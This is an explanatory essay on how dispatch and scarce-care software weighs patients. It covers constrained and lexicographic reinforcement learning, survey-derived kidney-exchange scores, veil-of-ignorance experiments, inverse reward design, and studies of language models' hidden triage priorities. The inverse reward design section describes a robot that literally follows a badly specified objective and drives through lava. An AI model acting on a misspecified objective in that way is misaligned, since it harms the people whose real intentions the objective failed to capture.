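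A strict order of priority works poorly when goals almost never tie, and better arithmetic doesn't fix this. If the first goal is the arrival time of severely injured patients in seconds, one plan nearly always beats the others by a second or two, so the lower goals almost never affect the choice. Saving one second for a severely injured patient would outweigh saving an hour for each of fifty other patients. The usual remedy is a tolerance, which lets the software give up, for example, up to two minutes on the first goal to improve the second. The service has to choose the size of the tolerance, which brings back part of the exchange rate that the strict order was supposed to avoid.

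### Constraints in reinforcement learning

Hua and Zaman note that exact methods for Markov decision processes work only for small systems. This is one reason to train a policy by trial and error instead. A reinforcement-learning agent normally maximises a single reward, so a designer needs a way to include a constraint. The Lagrangian method does this with a shadow price set during training.

Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$, let $J_c(\pi)$ be the quantity to limit, such as the mean wait of the severely injured, and let $d$ be the limit. The designer wants the highest $J_r$ with $J_c \le d$, and proceeds as follows:

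1. Start with a price $\lambda$ of zero.
2. Train the agent for a while on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the wait.
3. Measure $J_c$ in the simulator.
4. Change the price to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d))$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and go back to step 2.

The penalty on waiting rises while the mean wait is above the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose the limit is 15 minutes, the first policy gives a mean wait of 25 minutes, and each increase of 0.1 in the penalty shortens the mean wait by 5 minutes. The table shows the mean wait in successive rounds.

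| Round | Small steps ($\eta = 0.01$) | Large steps ($\eta = 0.03$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 15.6 |

With small steps the agent violates the limit in all five rounds, and with large steps it overshoots in both directions. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but an agent that learned on real calls would leave patients waiting too long while it searched for the right penalty. A service should train the agent in simulation and keep a fixed rule outside the learned policy that blocks forbidden decisions, such as sending the last advanced ambulance to a minor injury.

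The example assumes that waits change smoothly with the weight on the constraint, but in the shift example they jump. If the service requires an average of 1.5 severely injured patients per shift, a bonus below 2 makes the agent serve none of them and a bonus above 2 makes it serve all three. Training may therefore swing between the two policies indefinitely. Using each policy for half of the shifts meets the constraint, but leaves every severely injured patient unserved in the other half. Because the method limits an average over many shifts, a designer who wants protection within each shift has to constrain a per-shift measure, such as the share of shifts in which any severely injured patient waits more than an hour. This keeps the share low but doesn't guarantee protection in every shift.

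Lexicographic reinforcement learning gives the agent a separate estimate for each goal. The agent first keeps the actions that are best for the top goal, then chooses among them by the second. Learned estimates contain errors, so exact ties are rare. If the agent estimates a red patient's chance of survival at 0.912 with ambulance A and 0.911 with B, the difference may be noise, but a strict order would still require A. Designers again need a tolerance, and here the losses can accumulate. An agent that may give up 0.01 in survival at each decision could lose one expected life over a hundred decisions while staying within its tolerance every time.

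Much of the recent work on fairness in such systems concerns other services. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies many small decision problems that share a budget, with machine repair and taxi dispatch as its test cases. Assigning taxi rides purely for efficiency can systematically give the profitable trips to some drivers and not others. Ambulances are also a shared budget, but taking turns is less suitable for patients than for taxi drivers.

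### When no plan meets every constraint

Suppose five severely injured patients need 60 minutes each and the crew has 240 minutes in total. The crew cannot meet a constraint that it serve all five, so a solver returns an error message instead of a plan. This would happen after a train crash, when dispatchers most need a plan. With a learning agent, the Lagrangian method raises the penalty in every round because the violation never disappears, until the agent ignores everyone else and still violates the constraint.

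The simplest repair is a soft constraint. The software may leave $v$ of the five patients unserved, but it loses $p$ points for each. In the shift example, any $p$ above 2 makes the crew take four of the five. The shadow price then cannot exceed $p$, so the constraint becomes a weight again and can fail in the same way when severe jobs take longer.

Another repair is to decide in advance which constraints to relax first. A service could rank them in strict (lexicographic) order, first leaving as few severely injured patients unserved as possible, then keeping their waits short, then keeping the promises to everyone else. The solver then always finds some plan, and the severely injured lose their protection last. *An Analytical Approach for Dispatch Operations of Emergency Medical Services* cites earlier work that suggested denying service to less serious calls as one way to improve response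 times, which would drop the lowest-ranked promise entirely. V.K. and Roy found that only three of four constraints could hold at once, so a ranking may be necessary even without a disaster.

A service can also choose limits it has the capacity to meet. Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, study the promises a city makes about how soon it will deal with potholes and fallen trees. They model the queues for this work and optimise the promised times for both equity and efficiency. An ambulance service could set separate limits for ordinary days and major emergencies in the same way, provided that it publishes both and doesn't classify routinely busy days as emergencies.

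### Priority that rises with waiting

Strict priority for the severely injured can leave other patients waiting all day, and some of them will get worse. A woman tagged green at noon for stomach pain may have a ruptured appendix by evening.

Ageing, which gives each patient a score that rises while they wait, can help here too. PIMS's *Scientific Computation and Applied & Industrial Mathematics* (2013), a Canadian institute's announcement of a talk by Daniel Ding, describes a model of an overloaded queue with such scores. When a server becomes free, it takes the customer with the highest score, which depends on the customer's waiting time and type and on the type of server. The type of server matters for ambulances too, because a basic crew may be suitable for the third person in the queue but not the first.

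Suppose severely injured patients start with 60 points, lightly injured ones start with none, and everyone gains a point per minute. This is the same as taking calls in order of arrival after giving the severely injured an hour's head start. On a quiet day, when all waits are under an hour, the severely injured always go first. When the queue is three hours long, a man with a sprained wrist who called at 12:00 goes ahead of a woman with a crushed pelvis who called at 13:10. The rule therefore protects the severely injured less when the service is overloaded. Capping the lightly injured at 59 points prevents this, but then they can wait indefinitely again.

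Waiting time is an imperfect proxy for how much a patient has deteriorated. A sprained wrist is much the same after three hours, but stomach pain may have got worse. A call-taker who rings waiting patients every half hour and repeats the triage questions can move a patient with a ruptured appendix to red without raising the priority of one with a sprained wrist. This takes staff time, but it bases the change in priority on the patient's condition rather than the length of the wait.

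It is uncertain how much low priority harms patients. Konda and colleagues cite a 2004 study which found that dispatching in favour of high-priority calls did not affect deaths before hospital among low-priority patients. That measure leaves out pain, lasting damage and deaths a week later. Long waits can also distort the records. Earlier research cited in *An Analytical Approach for Dispatch Operations of Emergency Medical Services* found that high-priority patients are more likely than others to give up on an ambulance while waiting. If a service calculates waits only for the patients it reached, its figures look better because they omit severely injured people who left in a neighbour's car. A maximum-wait constraint should include their waits at least until they gave up.

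### Overstated severity

The more firmly a rule protects red calls, the more a patient gains from a red label. A weight of 4 quadruples the patient's importance, and a strict order puts the patient ahead of everyone labelled yellow or green. A frightened caller may then describe a bad cut as uncontrollable bleeding, and a nurse who has waited an hour for an ambulance may upgrade her patient to red out of kindness.

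Suppose a district has 100 calls, ten of them truly red, and enough ambulances to reach 20 quickly. If only those ten are labelled red, all ten get a quick response. If 30 other calls are also labelled red, 40 patients compete for 20 quick responses, and a truly red patient's chance of getting one falls to a half. A better dispatch algorithm can't fix this, because all 40 calls have the same label.

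A service can compare each label with what the crew finds on arrival, but a mismatch doesn't prove exaggeration. Park and Lee recommended rating unclear cases as high-risk, and V.K. and Roy likewise found it safe to over-respond when the risk is uncertain, though they warn that this badly strains the budget. An honest service will therefore have many red calls that turn out to be minor. It is more informative to compare call-takers or clinics that handle similar patients. If one clinic's red calls turn out to be minor twice as often as its neighbours', the service has reason to investigate.

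Giving the label less weight is safer than punishing callers for exaggerating, since someone who fears a fine may play down a heart attack. Dispatchers can send the first ambulance based on a red label from the phone call, then use the crew's assessment to decide whether to send more vehicles and which patient to take to hospital first.

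## Learning priorities from people, and language models that triage

A committee or an engineer usually picks the weights, limits and rankings. Researchers have tried to learn them from the public instead. They ask many people to choose between two patients, then fit a statistical model that turns the choices into numbers. Others skip the numbers and have a language model choose between the patients.

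### From survey answers to kidney matches

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used a survey to change which patients and donors were matched. If a woman needs a kidney and her brother is willing to donate but has the wrong blood type, they can swap donors with another pair when each donor suits the other pair's patient. Software looks for the set of swaps that helps the most patients, but several sets may tie. For example, if one pair has a type A patient and a type B donor, and two other pairs have a type B patient and a type A donor, only one of those two pairs can swap, and which one depends on details of the software.

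Freedman and colleagues wanted to replace that accident with a reason, so they asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which facts about a patient should and shouldn't count. Age came up 80 times as a fact that should count and 10 times as one that shouldn't. The figures were 53 and 5 for habits such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count. The researchers kept these three facts and gave each two values, which makes eight possible patients. Another 289 people then chose one patient from each of the 28 possible pairs, making 8,092 choices in total.

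The Bradley-Terry model, which also works for ranking players in a tournament, gives each patient $i$ a score $p_i$. It assumes that the chance of somebody choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

A program then finds the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the most preferred patient gets a score of 1.

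| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | healthy | 0.011 |
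| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

According to these scores, about 81% of people would choose the patient in the top row over the one below, since 1 / 1.236 ≈ 0.81.

The matching software ranks possible sets of matches in lexicographic order, first by the number of patients who get a kidney and then, to break ties, by the sum of those patients' scores. In 20 simulations of five years each, it matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. Every kind of patient had roughly the same chance without the scores, but with them, patients in the top row got a kidney nearly twice as often as patients in the bottom row. Almost all of the change was among hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB; other pairs usually found a match either way.

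The size of the scores hardly mattered. When Freedman and colleagues replaced them with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the matches barely changed.

### Why these scores can't set a dispatch weight

If an ambulance service copied this method exactly, its software would leave out all three severely injured people in the shift example, whatever the public prefers. Only one plan there serves twelve patients, so there is no tie for the public's preferences to break.

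Moving the scores into the main objective wouldn't work either, because they measure how many people agree, not how much a patient's care matters. If 99 people in 100 would send the ambulance to a crushed pelvis before a sprained wrist, the model gives the two patients scores of 99 and 1. That doesn't mean one crushed pelvis outweighs 98 sprained wrists. If all 100 people agreed, the ratio would have no upper limit. Freedman and colleagues make a similar point about the gap between their top two patients. They also decline to use the scores to choose between different numbers of patients, because they never asked about numbers in their survey.

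A dispatch survey would have to ask whether the crew should help one severely injured patient or $n$ lightly injured ones, and vary $n$. If half of the respondents chose the severely injured patient at $n = 6$, a weight of 6 would represent the median respondent. The survey would also have to describe what treatment achieves, because otherwise some respondents would picture version A, where a rescue restores most of a patient's health, and others version B, where it restores little.

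### Choosing without knowing one's own place

Survey answers can reflect self-interest. A healthy man who lives in a town has little to gain from a rule that protects villagers or people with chronic illnesses. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position they will occupy. He predicted that they would protect the worst off, while Harsanyi expected them to maximize total welfare.

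Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) with 2,508 people recruited online in the UK. Each participant joined a game with three other players, who were really computer programs. Every player harvested trees in their own field, and some fields had far more trees than others. Participants decided whether an AI assistant should harvest as many trees as possible, which meant working in the rich fields, or harvest trees for the players with the poorest fields. Only half of the participants knew which field was theirs when they decided.

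| Study | Participants | Difference from the first study | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | participants steered a figure through the fields | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | the options had only the labels "A" and "B", with charts | no significant effect |

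The odds ratio compares people behind the veil with people who knew their field. If 40% of those who knew their field chose to help the worst off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 63% of those behind the veil did. The two largest studies have the smallest effects and the narrowest intervals, so they are a better guide than the odds ratio of 9.3. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a blog post by two members of the team, reports the pattern for all five versions, but the fifth study doesn't support this.

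After the game, participants had to imagine a new round in a different field. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst off from behind the veil stood by that choice when it would now cost them money, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their field. Among those who had chosen the largest total and would now lose money by it, the figures were 29% and 33% respectively.

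The experiment gives little support to the idea that people who reject the largest total behind a veil simply want insurance against the worst position. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness explained 51.2%. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have used fairness to justify a choice they had made for another reason.

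The game involved trees, though, not patients, and a participant could lose at most a £1.50 bonus. It is closer to choosing between covering a town and covering a village than to triage, because the assistant achieves more per minute where the trees are dense. The game offered no mixed rule, such as guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximising the total. It also had four players with one field each, so it didn't test a choice between helping three people in great need and helping twelve in slight need. Weidinger and colleagues list healthcare among the areas that still need testing. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers call the study "only a part of the puzzle".

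When lives are at stake on both sides, the veil may push people the other way. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Huang, Greene and Bazerman titled *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of the public about rationing care for newborns, an overwhelming majority would send a lifeboat to save five people rather than one. The results don't have to conflict, because none of the six people in the lifeboat question is worse off than the others.

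### Treating the stated objective as a clue

The methods so far ask people about patients. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the objective a designer writes as evidence about the one she intended, even if she wrote it badly. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, over dirt where possible and not over grass. She forgets that the robot might meet lava, so her formula gives lava no penalty, and a robot that follows the formula literally drives straight through it.

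The method assumes that Alice chose a formula that works well in the places she had in mind. If $\tilde w$ is the set of weights she wrote and $w^*$ the set she really holds, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^* \cdot \phi\,]\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of what happens when the robot follows $\tilde w$ in those places, such as the time it spends on grass, and $\beta$ describes how good Alice is at writing objectives. The robot works backwards from what she wrote to a range of objectives she may have meant. None of her test maps contained lava, so a formula that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that doesn't. The robot can't tell which she meant, so it plans for the worst case.

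Suppose a designer, with ordinary days in mind, gives a dispatcher the objective "count patients served", which weights every patient at 1. On an ordinary day the crew has time for all fifteen patients, so any positive weight for the severely injured leads to the same plan. The designer's choice of 1 is therefore no evidence against a weight of 10. After a train crash the crew has only 240 minutes, and the two weights lead to different plans. The table shows how far each plan falls short of helping everybody when a lightly injured patient has a weight of 1.

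| Severely injured served | Shortfall if a severely injured patient counts 1 | Shortfall if they count 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30 |
| 1 | 5 | 23 |
| 2 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |

A planner that minimizes the worst shortfall serves all three severely injured patients. This result depends on the comparison with an ordinary day. If the planner used raw scores, leaving out the severely injured would score 12 whichever weight was right, while each other plan could score less, so a cautious planner would choose the plan the designer would have hated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a cautious planner needs a reference point, and in their tests a comparison with the behaviour in training worked best. The result also depends on the range of weights. If the planner considered no weight above 3, it would have no reason to leave the original plan.

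In the experiments, the robot trained on maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass and then moved to maps with 5% lava. The cautious robot largely avoided the lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and its software had no category for lava. Avoiding lava became much harder when the robot first sorted the ground into types it already knew, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target. Dispatch software has the same weakness if it receives only complaint codes. A call about a person trapped under a collapsed building might be coded as an ordinary "fall", and the software would have no sign that its designer hadn't foreseen the situation.

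Caution also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The robot can stop when it is unsure, but people die if a dispatcher holds its ambulances back. It may be better to use the method to detect the disagreement and then ask the officer in charge one question, such as whether the severely injured should still go first when that leaves nine others without help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be important. The method also can't infer an intention that is missing from the list of possible objectives, so someone must think to include severity before the crash.

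### Telling a language model whose priorities to follow

In the Moment, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds software for decisions on which experts disagree. One approach is to let the software follow a particular person's priorities instead of a single set for everyone. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, built a dataset of 62 medical-triage scenarios with DARPA funding. Each scenario tests one of six traits:

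| Trait | Meaning | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | keeping to the rules despite the circumstances | 3 |
| Fairness | treating people alike, whatever their group or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | preferring outcomes that vary less | 8 |
| Continuing care | staying with the current patient | 12 |
| Moral desert | favouring patients who behaved well | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | the best result for the group | 21 |

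In one scenario, a rural ambulance worker has already loaded a wounded man when she learns that he is a robber and that the shop clerk he shot is just as badly injured. The ambulance has room for only one patient. A model instructed to value continuing care keeps the robber aboard.

The models were Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, all small open models from 2023. The instructions described a trait and asked for a high or low level of it. The researchers also tried voting, in which they collected five answers under the "high" instructions and five under the "low" ones, then counted the answers for the unwanted level as votes against. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the expected answer about half of the time without instructions. With instructions, this rose to 79.6% for high levels and 76.1% for low ones, and with voting, to 83.0% and 86.4%. Falcon hardly improved, and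 for high levels it got worse.

These percentages measure obedience, scored against answers that the scenario's author matched to each trait and a colleague checked. None of the six traits gives priority to the most severely injured, so a model could score 100% on "fairness" and still leave them until last.

The labels can also hide what happens to individual patients. In another scenario, a medic with six casualties can give them all a moderate chance of survival, or treat three himself and leave the other three with a low chance under an inexperienced colleague. The dataset labels the second plan "high risk aversion". This makes sense for the total number of survivors. If the chances are 90% and 10% instead of 50% each, for example, the expected number is still three, and the actual number varies less. But the plan is far more dangerous for the three patients left with the colleague, which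 a service that told its software to be risk-averse might not expect.

Later work takes the same approach with different techniques. In a demonstration from *ALIGN* (2025), a model instructed to value moral desert gives a person who tried to stop a thief priority for treatment over the thief. *DecisionFlow* (2025) has a model extract the facts about patients and treatments from a scenario as a separate task. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) shows a model other experts' triage decisions instead of naming a trait, and asks the model to let those decisions influence its own. In the Moment has also funded research outside emergency care, including *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025).

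### The priorities a model has by default

If nobody states a priority, a model still acts as if it had one. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, worked out what it is. They asked models to estimate the probability that a patient needs emergency care, and separately asked whether to send the patient to an emergency department. A model that sends patients at a low probability behaves as if missing an emergency were much worse than an unnecessary visit. If a missed emergency is $c$ times as bad, sending the patient is right whenever the probability exceeds

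$$\frac{1}{1 + c}.$$

For $c = 1$ this is 50%, and for $c = 10$ about 9%.

The study reanalyses a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, caught about 48% of clear emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100%, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%. All three, and GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, ranked patients well by how likely they were to need emergency care. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute much of the difference to hidden priorities and less to medical knowledge.

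When the instructions said that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without raising more false alarms. Changing the priorities alone would normally cause some extra false alarms, so the instructions probably also made its decisions more consistent. The stronger GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini with little reasoning barely adjusted. Yamin and colleagues couldn't reproduce ChatGPT Health because its version and instructions aren't public.

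The study scores the models against physicians' labels rather than comparing them with physicians at work. It also judges one patient at a time. In ambulance dispatch, a false alarm keeps a vehicle from being used elsewhere, and how much that matters changes from hour to hour. A ratio written into the instructions on a quiet day would be out of date after a crash. The AI prompts that steer some Seattle callers to a nurse line must also reflect such a balance, whether or not anyone has written it down.

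Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models 14 choices between two kidney patients and repeated each choice 60 times. The models, all from 2024 and 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Like most people in an earlier survey, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They differed from people, and from each other, on whether to favour patients with dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer dependants.

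People's answers varied far more than any one model's. About 17% of human answers went against the majority, while Llama 3.3 went against its own usual choice in 0.2% of cases and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 6.2%, with the other models in between. The comparison is a little unfair, since asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking a crowd. But a city that used one model for every call would get this uniformity. The models rarely chose a coin toss when the researchers allowed one. Training on a small number of human decisions brought the models closer to people's choices and made them express more indecision, though still not in the way people do.

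A model may answer consistently when a question is repeated but differently when it is reworded. Dickerson and colleagues cite work by Schröder and colleagues showing that small changes to the instructions substantially altered models' answers, even for models trained to imitate human judgments. But Yamin and colleagues found that stating the probability threshold instead of the cost ratio made little difference. Their models' default priorities did shift with the amount of reasoning, so a cheaper setting with less reasoning could change who gets care.

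A stricter test changes only details that ought to be irrelevant. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) examines ten models that rate children in an emergency department on a five-level urgency scale. It keeps the symptoms identical and varies details such as how the child arrived, how often the family has come before or how crowded the department is. A dispatch service could run the same test before buying a system. Crowding may properly affect which patient gets the next ambulance, but it shouldn't lower the urgency rating of a child's injury.

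Models do not always reproduce people's preferences. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models largely match people in holding patients responsible for damage they do to their own health, but overwhelmingly reject letting this affect who gets scarce care. That is hard to reconcile with the kidney study, where models favoured lighter drinkers. The models may have treated drinking as a sign of how well a transplant would work rather than as a fault, or the two sets of questions may have prompted different answers.

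### Objections to copying people's choices

Quick answers may not be people's considered views. Participants in the kidney survey took seven minutes on average, and the fastest took about three, to make 28 life-and-death choices. The average was 15 seconds per choice. Few of them would have known the outlook for a patient with skin cancer in remission. An ambulance service could give a panel of residents more time, expert advice and a chance to argue, then ask them again. The veil experiment suggests also asking whether people stand by a rule after learning that it would disadvantage them. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange, and want patients, donors and surgeons to help set them.

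Averaging can also erase a minority's view. By the kidney scores, about 66% of people would choose the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks over the 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer. The other 34% would choose the younger patient, but he loses every tie between the two, as he would if the split were 51 to 49. A lottery weighted by the votes would give him about a third of the kidneys, but it would also treat identical patients differently for no medical reason. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addresses differences between people's preferences, and Freedman and colleagues mention modeling each person's judgments and letting the models vote. This preserves the disagreement until the votes are counted, though the larger group can still win every time.

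Turning to experts doesn't remove disagreement. Physicians were unsure whether 384 of the 960 original cases in the ChatGPT Health test needed an emergency department immediately. The In the Moment program would deal with disagreement by having software follow a chosen expert, but a patient's chances could then depend on which expert's priorities the software was following that day. Freedman and colleagues also doubt that medical training helps anyone judge whether having small children should count.

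The most serious worry is that the public holds prejudices no system should learn. One reply is to limit the information the software receives. Most participants in the kidney study rejected race as a criterion, and the researchers left it out. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* considers this kind of deliberate ignorance for people, institutions and machines. But a majority vote is a weak safeguard. A criminal record passed, with nine people in favor of counting it and four against, and was excluded only because so few people had mentioned it. Other facts can also act as proxies for an excluded one. An ambulance dispatcher needs the caller's address, which may reveal a good deal about income and race, so a service would still have to test its decisions for bias.

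Publishing the weights lets people challenge them, as they can with NICE's weights for severe illness. The alternative is often worse. Freedman and colleagues describe the weights in most working kidney exchanges as often opaque and set ad hoc by a committee. Callers may learn from published weights what to exaggerate, but readers can also find plain mistakes. In the kidney paper's second set of scores, each disadvantage should multiply a patient's score by a fixed factor. A young patient scores 0.291 with heavy drinking alone and 0.132 with cancer alone, so a young patient with both should score 0.291 × 0.132 = 0.038. The table instead lists 0.089 for that patient and 0.038 for a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. Several rows appear to have been swapped. The simulations used the other set of scores, so the mistake didn't affect who got a kidney in them.
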